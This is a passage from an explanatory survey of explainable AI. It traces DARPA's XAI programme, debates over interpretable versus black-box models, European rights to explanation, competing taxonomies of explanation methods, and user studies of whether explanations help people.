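Van Lent and colleagues acknowledge that the system could not explain why the platoon should secure the perimeter first. Its developers had programmed the order of the tasks without recording the reasons, so the first system called "explainable AI" had the limitation that Clancey and Swartout had described two decades earlier. The system also used no machine learning.

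### DARPA's programme

DARPA formulated its programme in 2015 and funded research from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), lists MYCIN, Swartout's later work and the Army game as forerunners. It attributes the new problem partly to AI's success. Rule-based systems could explain themselves but were expensive and coped badly with the real world, while the learned models that replaced them were more effective and harder to explain.

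Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, define explainable AI as a system that can explain its reasons to a person, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and give an idea of how it will behave in the future. The intended user was someone who depends on the system, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of its recommendations to pursue.

DARPA considered "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent" as alternatives. It chose "explainable" because it wanted systems that people could understand through effective explanations, and because the programme included the psychology of explanation. It therefore planned to judge explanations by their effect on people, measuring users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their task performance, and whether they trusted the system to the right degree. The closest measure to a test of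 faithfulness was whether users could predict what the system would do.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) told applicants to expect eight to twelve development teams, at about $800,000 to $2 million a year each. DARPA selected eleven. Five worked on data analysis, such as recognising activities in video, three on autonomous systems such as drones, and three on both. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory handled evaluation. Clancey, who had earlier criticised MYCIN, records in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* that he was part of the psychology team.

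### Three strategies under one name

DARPA's call for proposals suggested three strategies:

- **Deep explanation** changes a neural network or its training so that it learns features that are easier to explain, or adds a component that produces explanations.
- **Interpretable models** replace the network with something more structured, such as a short list of if-then rules or a model of causes and effects.
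- **Model induction** leaves the original model alone, experiments with its inputs and outputs, and builds an approximate model that people can understand. DARPA's example was LIME.

When the model is a list of rules, the rules explain its decisions accurately because they are what produces them. An induced model only approximates the original, and Slack and colleagues later showed how a dishonest developer could exploit such approximations.

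Deep explanation alone covers a wide range of methods. One proposal was to train a second network to write explanations the way other networks caption photos, without explicitly identifying the features that the first network uses. For example, the second network might write that a bird is a downy woodpecker because it has a red spot on its crown. Even if the bird has that spot, the sentence is not evidence that the first network used it.

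The slides in Gunning (2017), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list what each team planned to build. Five of the eleven show the range:

| Team leader | Model | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Raytheon BBN | deep networks, with labels for individual units and Grad-CAM heat maps | pictures, examples and written arguments for and against an answer |
| Charles River Analytics | a causal model, built by experimenting with a trained system | a narrative of causes and effects |
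| University of Texas at Dallas | a probabilistic logic model without deep learning | diagrams through which the user can correct the model |
| Texas A&M University | a deep model for predictions and a simpler one for explanations | interactive displays of the features behind a prediction |
| Rutgers University | a model that selects examples | faces similar and dissimilar to one that the system labelled "angry" |

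A Grad-CAM map shows which parts of a photograph raised a score, and a set of similar faces helps the user guess what kind of face the system labels "angry". Neither describes how the system computes its output from the input. Both are called "explainable AI" because they aim to help a user, even though they explain different things.

### A graph without data

All three strategies were meant to overcome what the call described as an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. The most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were often the hardest to explain, while the easiest to explain, such as decision trees, were less accurate. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph that plots about a dozen methods by accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other.

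They call the graph notional, meaning that it illustrates an idea rather than plotting measurements. When the programme ended, DARPA was still using the graph, still labelled "notional", in Turek's slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*.

Rudin used the graph as an example of a widespread and mistaken belief. Its axes have no units, and it doesn't come from an experiment. It also isn't clear which versions of the methods it compares. Comparing a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network would exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. DARPA's first example of an interpretable model was Bayesian rule lists, which Rudin had helped to develop.

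Rudin argues that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate, though they can be. When the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age or number of past crimes, Rudin reports that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well once the data are carefully prepared. Part of the argument is that many different models may fit the same data almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, one is likely to be simple.

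Rudin's team tried to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included repair notes and cable accounts from as early as the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance more by examining the models, finding errors in the data or in its own assumptions, and preparing the data again. Readable models made this easier, so interpretability increased accuracy in this project.

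For high-stakes decisions, Rudin adds practical objections to black boxes. The COMPAS risk score doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is, and a judge who cannot see inside the model may not know this. The many factors in COMPAS also leave room for typing mistakes. If a form has 130 answers, clerks enter 1% of them incorrectly, and the mistakes are independent, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

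1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 0.73

A rule based on age and past crimes has far fewer entries to get wrong. Rudin suggests that such rules are less common partly because companies cannot easily charge for them.

Rudin would also call an approximation of a black box a "summary of predictions" instead of an explanation. She believes the news organisation ProPublica confused the two when it fitted a simple model that included race to the COMPAS scores and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. She says COMPAS may not use race directly.

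### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Results on tabular data, which come in rows and columns, partly support Rudin. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that generalised additive models remain competitive with neural networks on such data, particularly on small datasets. These models apply a separate function to each input and add up the results:

prediction = constant + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …

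A user can plot each function and see exactly what each input contributes. But these models lose accuracy when the effect of one input depends strongly on others, as in the earlier example x₁² × x₂. If each input is 0 or 1 and all four combinations are equally common, the best additive model predicts 0.75 instead of 1 when both are 1.

Preparing the data differently can remove this loss of accuracy. For positive inputs, the logarithm of x₁² × x₂ is 2 log x₁ + log x₂, so an additive model can predict it exactly. But someone has to notice this, and not every dataset can be simplified this way.

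The same paper notes that boosted decision trees generally outperform deep networks on tabular data. This contradicts the order of methods on DARPA's graph, but it doesn't show that simple models are enough, because a boosted model adds up the outputs of many trees and is much harder to follow than a single tree.

In *XNNTab* (2025), simpler interpretable models did worse than the paper's own neural network on nearly all the tabular datasets tested. The network is also meant to be interpretable, because it uses a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It matched the black-box models on some datasets and came slightly below the best of them on another. These results don't measure whether people can follow such a network as easily as three rules about age and past crimes.

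The result also depends on which interpretable model researchers choose, and a black box can look necessary just because they tried only one interpretable alternative. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable models on 216 tabular datasets. Explainable boosting machines (a form of additive model) and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula) were best at predicting numbers, but no method was reliably ahead at predicting categories. Models designed to be especially compact took much longer to train.

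Rudin's position is harder to defend for images, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own and deep networks perform much better than older methods. Rudin argues that researchers can still build some interpretability into these networks. In 2018, Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li, Rudin and others introduced ProtoPNet, which identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical parts from training images. A user can see, for example, that the network matched the bird's head with the head of a known clay-coloured sparrow. ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the ordinary networks it was built from.

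In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that ProtoPNet's explanations could mislead. Slight changes to a photograph, or ordinary JPEG compression, could alter which parts the network treated as similar, in ways that made no sense to a person. The comparison is part of ProtoPNet's computation, but the network's measure of similarity differs from the user's. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's view that researchers should test claims of inherent interpretability.

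DARPA's own programme produced evidence that explanation and accuracy can improve together. Turek describes a method called Guided Zoom, which checks whether the part of an image that led to a network's decision resembles the evidence for the predicted class in the training data. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs, and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The classifier was still a deep network, not one of the simple models that Rudin prefers. On the evidence so far, the trade-off exists for some combinations of data and model but not others, so a single curve cannot represent it.

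### A right to an explanation

European law created another demand for explanations. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, the year of DARPA's call. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman soon argued that the regulation would give people a "right to explanation" of algorithmic decisions. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed. The regulation mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding. The binding articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, which the three took to mean a general description of the system. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

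The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough.

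The court added that it might be enough to tell a person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests of both sides.

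Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds an explicit right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of AI system that the Act lists as high-risk, including systems for hiring and credit scoring. A person has this right if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's provision, it also applies when a human makes the final decision. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but does not have to describe the model's internal computation.

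The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which Article 86 applies. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The proposal kept the date for Article 86 but would postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, and the Article 86 right depends on that classification.

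## How do the taxonomies of explainable AI sort the methods?

DARPA's three strategies were one way to sort a quickly growing field, and surveys have proposed many others. Some surveys group methods by how much of the network they use, and others by what they explain or who needs the explanation, so the same method can fall into very different categories. The surveys also define "interpretable" and "explainable" differently.

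### Inside the network, or only its inputs and outputs

The oldest of these classifications covers the rule extraction of the 1990s. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, described each method along five dimensions, which El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, explain in a review of 89 papers:

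- the form of the rules, such as plain if-then rules or "at least m of these n conditions"
- translucency, or how far the method looks inside the network
- portability, or whether the method needs a special network or a special kind of training
- the quality of the rules, which includes their accuracy, their fidelity to the network, their consistency across training runs, and how easy they are to understand
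- the complexity of the algorithm, or how fast its running time grows

Later surveys of rule extraction mainly sorted methods by translucency. A decompositional method writes rules for each hidden and output unit and then combines them. A pedagogical method uses only the network's inputs and outputs. An eclectic method examines the units but writes rules that link inputs directly to outputs.

Suppose a unit has three on-or-off inputs with weights 3, 2 and 2 and a bias of −4, and is on when the sum is positive. A decompositional method can use these weights to derive the rule "on if the first input and at least one other are on". A pedagogical method would try all eight input combinations, find the three that switch the unit on, and arrive at the same rule. In a larger network, the decompositional method has to derive rules for every unit and substitute them into one another. A unit with 20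 inputs has more than a million combinations, so a method that searches through them soon becomes too slow. Decompositional methods also assume that hidden units have only a few distinct values, such as on and off, which is often only roughly true.

TREPAN, which only queries the network, is clearly pedagogical. Thrun's validity interval analysis is harder to classify. It computes intervals for the hidden units from the network's weights, so it fits the definition of eclectic better, but *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) lists it as pedagogical.

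Modern surveys use similar distinctions under other names. A model-agnostic method works on any kind of model, while a model-specific method works only on the kind it was designed for. El Mekkaoui and colleagues compare both translucency and portability to this distinction, but in another passage they compare portability to the distinction between intrinsic and post hoc methods.

### Lipton's argument about "interpretability"

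By 2016, researchers often called a model interpretable without saying what they meant. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) considered whether everyone shared an unwritten definition or the term had no clear definition. After comparing the literature, Lipton concluded that the word covered several distinct ideas.

Lipton starts with why people want interpretability. The usual tests of a model only compare its predictions with the correct answers, so anyone who also wants an interpretation must care about something these tests don't measure. Lipton found five such aims: trust, discovering causes, performing well in new conditions, informing a human decision-maker, and fairness.

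These aims can require different explanations. In one well-known case, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This matched the data, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed such treatment, it would have withheld from patients with asthma the care that had kept their risk low. To catch this problem, a doctor has to know how the model uses asthma. But a doctor who only wants help with a diagnosis may need just a few similar past cases, which reveal little about how the model works.

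Even a single aim, such as trust, can be ambiguous. If trusting a model means expecting it to be accurate, a good test score is enough without an interpretation. If it means being willing to hand over control, it also matters which cases the model gets wrong. When a model fails only where people also fail, using it in place of a person does no extra harm.

Lipton then separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which gives other useful information about it. Transparency can mean three things:

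- **Simulatability.** A person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability.** Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- **Algorithmic transparency.** People understand the learning algorithm and can, for example, prove that training will reach a unique solution.

Lipton uses these distinctions to challenge the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. Linear models have algorithmic transparency because their training is well understood. But nobody can work through a model with thousands of inputs by hand, and a model whose inputs are complicated combinations of the original data is not decomposable. A linear model's weights can also mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the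 model also includes old age or a weak immune system.

People are not transparent in any of these senses. They give post hoc explanations of their decisions that can be false. Lipton mentions colleges whose appeals to "leadership" or "originality" in admissions disguised racial discrimination. Lipton therefore wants anyone who calls a model interpretable to say which meaning they intend, and anyone who proposes a post hoc method to state its purpose and show that the method achieves it.

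### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, settled for one broad definition, the ability to explain something or present it to a human in understandable terms. They classified the ways of testing it instead of the methods:

| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | experts doing the real task | doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations |
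| Human-grounded | lay people doing a simpler task | people predict a model's output from an input and an explanation |
| Functionally-grounded | nobody | a formula scores the explanation, for example by its length |

Tests that don't involve people cost little, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate when earlier experiments have shown that the formula they use reflects what people understand.

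They also argue that some systems, such as those that sort letters by postal code, need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because long use has shown that the system works. People need explanations when they cannot specify the problem completely, for instance because nobody can list every way a complex system might fail. This is close to Lipton's point about aims that test scores don't measure.

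Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to derive categories of interpretability from data. Researchers would fill a large table with the results of each method on each real task, then look for hidden factors that explain the results. Two possible factors were the user's available time and knowledge of the task. Filling the table would be expensive because every cell would need its own experiment.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) keeps the names of the three levels of evaluation but uses "functionally-grounded" for evaluations that measure how accurately an explanation reflects the model. A decision tree of depth three would score well under the original meaning if the measure was length, but poorly under the later one if it often disagreed with the network it was meant to explain.

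### Four problems

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, sort methods first by the problem they address:

- **Model explanation** means finding an understandable model that imitates the whole black box, as TREPAN does.
- **Outcome explanation** means finding an understandable model that imitates the black box for a single case, as LIME does.
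- **Inspection** means producing a picture or text that shows how the black box works or why it favours some predictions.
- **Transparent box design** means training an understandable model directly on the data.

They then sort by the form of the explanation, the kind of black box and the type of data. Grad-CAM, for example, addresses outcome explanation by producing heat maps for deep networks that process images. Someone with a particular model and dataset can use this scheme to look up suitable methods. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) later rearranged the scheme to sort by type of data first.

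Guidotti and colleagues also found little in the literature about the people who use explanations. They treat the user's available time as one dimension of interpretability, because someone facing a disaster needs a simpler explanation than someone reviewing a loan. But none of the works they reviewed had measured how long people take to understand an explanation.

### The network as a program

Gilpin and colleagues sort the methods into three categories. The first explains a network's processing, or why a particular input leads to a particular output, much like following the steps of a running program. The second explains its representation, or what information the network contains, much like examining a program's data structures. The third covers networks designed to be easier to explain, such as those that use attention or write a sentence to justify each answer.

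A neural network's processing is hard to explain because it involves so many operations. ResNet, a popular image network, performs about ten billion to classify one image. LIME reduces this complexity by fitting a simple substitute model, and a saliency map does so by highlighting a small part of the input. Researchers who study representations can instead work with ResNet's roughly 100 layers, and examine whole layers, single units, or directions that combine several units.

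Each category has its own suggested tests. Researchers can compare a substitute model's outputs with the network's, and a saliency map with the effect of covering parts of the image. They can test a representation on another task, or check whether it reveals a bias they planted in the network. Gilpin and colleagues suggest human judgement for networks that produce their own explanations, but warn that people prefer simple explanations and that this test can reward explanations for being persuasive.

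### Explanations for an audience

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges toward Responsible AI*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) reviewed about 400 works. They define explainable AI as AI that gives details or reasons to make its functioning clear to a given audience. Their taxonomy mainly divides methods into transparent models and post hoc explanations. They list six kinds of post hoc explanation: text, visual explanations, local explanations, examples, simplification (building a simpler model that imitates the original) and feature relevance (scoring the inputs).

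These six categories overlap because they are based on different criteria. "Visual" describes the format of an explanation, "local" its coverage, and "simplification" how it is made. A heat map for one photograph is visual and local, and it also scores the inputs.

Because the definition includes the audience, the same model can fall on both sides of the main division, between transparent models and those that need post hoc explanation. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, is transparent to a statistician, but other people may need a post hoc visualisation to understand it.

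### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

The later surveys provide a test of Lipton's argument. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues found nine goals for explainability in the literature, including privacy and letting users interact with a model. They reported that almost none of the papers fully agreed on what an explainable model should achieve. Relatively few papers stated trust as their goal, though it is often named as the main purpose of explainability.

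Definitions of the two words also differ. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) add another version in *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability.

| Source | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin | people can follow the model from the start | someone builds a second model to explain a black box |
| Gilpin and colleagues | people can understand a description of the system's internals | the description is also complete enough to predict behaviour and to audit |
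| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | the model makes sense to an observer as it is | the model, or a method applied to it, makes its workings clear |
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | understanding how the system works inside | understanding why it gave an output |

Papers use "explainable" and "interpretable" differently, so readers have to check what each paper means by them. Gilpin and colleagues consider every explainable model interpretable, while Rudin writes that researchers resort to explanation when a model is not interpretable. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call it a misuse to treat the two words as interchangeable, yet their own glossary defines interpretability as the ability to explain, which is nearly Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition.

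Even Lipton's more precise terms changed meaning. Lipton applied "algorithmic transparency" to the learning algorithm, but *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses it for understanding how a finished model produces its output. Its example is a method that gives a new case the label of the most similar known case.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues arrange the three kinds of transparency as levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Under Lipton's definitions, however, a model can be simulatable without being algorithmically transparent. For example, a person can easily work through the calculations of Rumelhart and colleagues' symmetry detector, which has only two hidden units, but it lacks algorithmic transparency because nothing guaranteed in advance that gradient descent would find its weights.

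Some taxonomies use different names for the same ideas. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) matches simulatability and decomposability to what Christoph Molnar calls holistic and modular global interpretability. But a decade after Lipton's paper, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* still describes interpretability as an ill-defined concept that researchers often treat as a single property.

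### Six methods in three schemes

The table places six methods from this history in three of the schemes. Most of the placements for decision trees, LIME and integrated gradients come from the surveys. The other placements are based on the surveys' definitions, applied to methods that the surveys do not discuss or that appeared after them.

| Method | Guidotti and colleagues | Gilpin and colleagues | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues |
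|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree, trained on data | transparent box design | no place, since the scheme covers deep networks | transparent model |
| LIME | outcome explanation | processing | simplification, local explanation |
| Integrated gradients | inspection | processing | feature relevance |
| Karpathy's quote cell | inspection | representation (units) | visual explanation |
| Probe | inspection, loosely | representation (layers or directions) | no clear place |
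| Sparse autoencoder | inspection, loosely | representation (directions) | no clear place |

The schemes agree most closely on LIME, which they classify as a simple model that approximates the original around one input. The two broader schemes also agree on the decision tree, but only because it learned directly from the data. The categories depend on a model's purpose as well as its form, so if someone trained the same tree to imitate a network, Guidotti and colleagues would class it as a model explanation, Gilpin and colleagues as an explanation of processing, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues as a simplification.

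The taxonomies conflict most clearly over integrated gradients. Gilpin and colleagues group it with Grad-CAM because both methods score the parts of an input for one output. Guidotti and colleagues put Grad-CAM under outcome explanation and integrated gradients under inspection. Their definition of outcome explanation requires a simple model that imitates the black box, but neither method provides one, so the definition cannot justify separating them.

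Guidotti and colleagues list Radford's sentiment unit under inspection, which is a close precedent for classifying the quote cell. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues mention a technique for finding interpretable cells in LSTMs and GRUs, apparently that of Karpathy and colleagues. They describe it as based on n-grams and group it with methods that rely mainly on feature relevance. However, Karpathy and colleagues used n-gram models only as a comparison, and their coloured text shows the value of a cell, not how much each character contributed to the output. Under the definitions in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' survey, this is a visual explanation.

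Probes and sparse autoencoders fit badly into taxonomies built around explaining outputs. A probe neither imitates the network nor scores its inputs. Gilpin and colleagues put probes in two categories, because a probe can test what a whole layer contains or identify one direction within it. The category of a sparse autoencoder also depends on how it is used. It describes representations when applied to a trained network, but a network built with one from the start, as in *XNNTab*, produces its own explanations.

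None of the three schemes has a category for circuits. The closest match is decompositional rule extraction, which Gilpin and colleagues include under processing. Like circuit analysis, it describes what each unit computes and how the units combine.

### Comparing the taxonomies

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had similar problems when they sorted deep learning methods by both their own scheme and an extended version of Gilpin's. Their scheme separated two saliency methods because one was for image networks and the other for recurrent networks, while Gilpin's put them together. Gilpin's also divided other methods, which they had grouped as simplifications, into processing and representation. They saw value in both arrangements, since someone looking for the cause of a failure may need to examine either the network's steps or the information it holds.

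Timo Speith, who reviewed taxonomies of explainable AI in 2022, also argued that relying on a single one may not be enough.

Some methods do not fit well in any scheme that sorts mainly by inputs and outputs. Influence functions, for instance, trace a prediction back to the training examples that shaped it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues discuss them under feature relevance, although influence functions score training examples rather than input variables. Barez and colleagues put such methods in a separate category, training data attribution.

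### Where newer schemes put mechanistic interpretability

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat mechanistic interpretability as a part of explainable AI and classify it as post hoc and model-specific. These labels also describe Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, so they do little to set it apart. Within mechanistic interpretability, the two researchers therefore add three axes of their own:

- the part of the network under study, from a single neuron to a circuit
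- the task, such as locating a feature, discovering a circuit, or separating features that share a neuron
- whether researchers only observe the network or also intervene in it

Barez and colleagues, who focus on transformers and AI safety, sort methods by the evidence they provide. They separate mechanistic analysis from behavioural tests, attribution methods, and probes and other concept-based methods. Mechanistic analysis must examine the model's internals and support causal claims through interventions such as ablation. A probe alone does not qualify, but it can become part of a mechanistic analysis if researchers use the direction it finds to change the model's behaviour.

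The two schemes classify the quote cell differently. Observing a cell can count as mechanistic interpretability under Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's scheme. It does not meet the conditions of Barez and colleagues, because nobody intervened on the cell, but they still include Karpathy and colleagues' work in the field's history. Lakretz and colleagues' study of number agreement meets both conditions because it removed units and measured the effect.

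Sorting methods by evidence helps readers judge how far to believe a result. But Barez and colleagues point out that interventions also differ in what they prove. Showing that changing one component alters a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it.

### Choosing a method and checking it

A taxonomy can help researchers find methods that suit their model, data and question. It can also prevent unfair comparisons between methods designed for different questions, such as a probe and a saliency map. If it suggests tests for each category, as Gilpin's does, researchers can start checking their results with those tests.

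A method's place in a taxonomy does not show whether its results are faithful to the network. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues discuss guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM together, as ways to map an output back onto an image, but of the two, only Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle included fidelity among their dimensions, but researchers have to measure it for each set of rules and each network.

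The same is true of the mechanistic category. Barez and colleagues include sparse autoencoders in it, but warn that many of the features these autoencoders extract may play no causal role in the model.

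## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful to a model without involving users. But explainable AI aims to help people, and only experiments with people can show whether it does. Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow said in a talk at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, that many studies in the field don't include people. Those that do often find that explanations increase trust, but the evidence that explanations improve decisions is weaker.

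### What to measure

The effects on users that DARPA planned to measure included the user's understanding of the system, which Gunning and Aha call a "mental model". Another was appropriate trust, because more trust is not always better. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One user rejects exactly the 20 wrong answers and gets all 100 right. Another also rejects 20 answers, but at random, and gets about 68 right. Both users accepted the AI's advice equally often, but the second would have gotten more right by accepting all of it. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance.

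Few studies in medicine measure reliance. The tables in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) list 27 studies that measured how useful explanations were, 23 that measured performance, and two that measured reliance.

### DARPA's evaluations

DARPA's plan had four experimental conditions:

| Condition | What users worked with |
|---|---|
| No explanation | the explainable system, showing only its outputs |
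| Explanation | the same system, explaining every output |
| Partial explanation | the same system, with parts of the explanations left out |
| Control | a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself |

The first two conditions use the same model, so any difference between them comes from the explanations. The control condition is needed because the explainable model might be less accurate than an ordinary one. Users might then do better with its explanations than without them, but still do worse than they would with the ordinary system. In the first phase, each team chose its own test problem, which makes the teams' results hard to compare.

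In 2021, Turek reported on user studies with 12,700 participants, 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example online workers. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough that people needed help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They helped more when the AI was wrong, and especially in unusual cases. Turek's slides give no effect sizes for these findings.

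In one study, radiologists saw example images meant to explain how an algorithm diagnosed collapsed lungs. They predicted the algorithm's answer more accurately than they diagnosed the condition themselves. The examples apparently gave them a good mental model of the algorithm, but this is not evidence that their diagnoses improved.

### Why this and not that?

Miller (2017) argued in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, and drew four main conclusions.

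People ask contrastive questions. They want to know why one thing happened instead of another, which Miller calls the foil. Miller's example is a program that classifies arthropods by their features:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

If someone asks why the program labelled an image "fly" and not "beetle", the answer is that the animal has five eyes. If they ask why it chose "fly" and not "bee", the number of eyes is irrelevant, and the answer is that the animal has two wings and no stinger. An attribution method that gives each feature one score for "fly" cannot account for both answers.

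People also rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They are content with one or two causes, though biases influence which ones they choose. They find explanations that cite causes more satisfying than explanations that cite probabilities. Finally, explanation is social, because a good explainer considers what the other person already believes.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that an explanation should contrast the AI's answer with the one the user would probably have given, so that it addresses the gap in the user's reasoning.

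Miller's sources are about how people explain things to each other in everyday life. They are a good guide to what users will find natural and satisfying, but a satisfying explanation can still lead to a bad decision.

### Clear models and house prices

Rudin recommends models that people can follow from the start. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants to test whether such models help people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. For some the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used eight. Some could see the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. All groups saw the same predictions for all but one apartment, so differences in behaviour came almost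 entirely from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow these predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following them more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than its users on ordinary apartments.

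The model added $350,000 for every bathroom. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the predicted price was much too high. People who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who could not, although they might have been expected to notice the error. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to a tenth, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw the model. This allowed the researchers to calculate

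weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who raises their estimate from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after seeing a prediction of $1.4 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight of advice was also about the same for the clear two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature one. But people who saw the model's weights were better at correcting its mistakes than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already looked at the apartments on their own.

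The fourth experiment supported this idea. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore suspect that seeing the weights overloads people with information, so they overlook unusual apartments.

### Can users predict the model?

Researchers often test how well people understand a model by asking them to guess its output, but this test is easy to design badly. LIME's explanations include the predicted probability, so a user who sees the explanation of a test case can read the answer from it. If the model is usually right, users can also guess its output by solving the task themselves.

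*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) avoided both problems. Participants never saw explanations of the test cases, and the model was right in only half of those cases. The researchers recruited 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 responses. The students predicted a network's outputs for film reviews or for records of people's incomes, first without explanations and then with them. Some tests used new inputs, and others used edited versions of inputs the students could see.

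The table shows how many percentage points the students' accuracy changed after they received explanations. Without explanations, their average accuracy was about 63% on reviews and 71% on income records.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor (a rule that nearly guarantees the output) | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype (a similar training example) | +3.7 | +1.7 |
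| Decision boundary (edits that change the output) | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

The margins of error are wide, from about 9 to 13 points, and only LIME's gain on income records is clearly above zero. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same responses by type of test instead, prototypes improved predictions for edited inputs by 9.5 points. Two of the 20 comparisons therefore gave clear results, but at the usual 5% threshold chance alone would produce about one even if no explanation helped.

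The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. LIME had the highest average rating for film reviews, 4.8 out of 7, although it barely changed the students' accuracy on them. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions, so users' ratings of an explanation may reveal little about whether they understand the model.

### Better decisions or more agreement?

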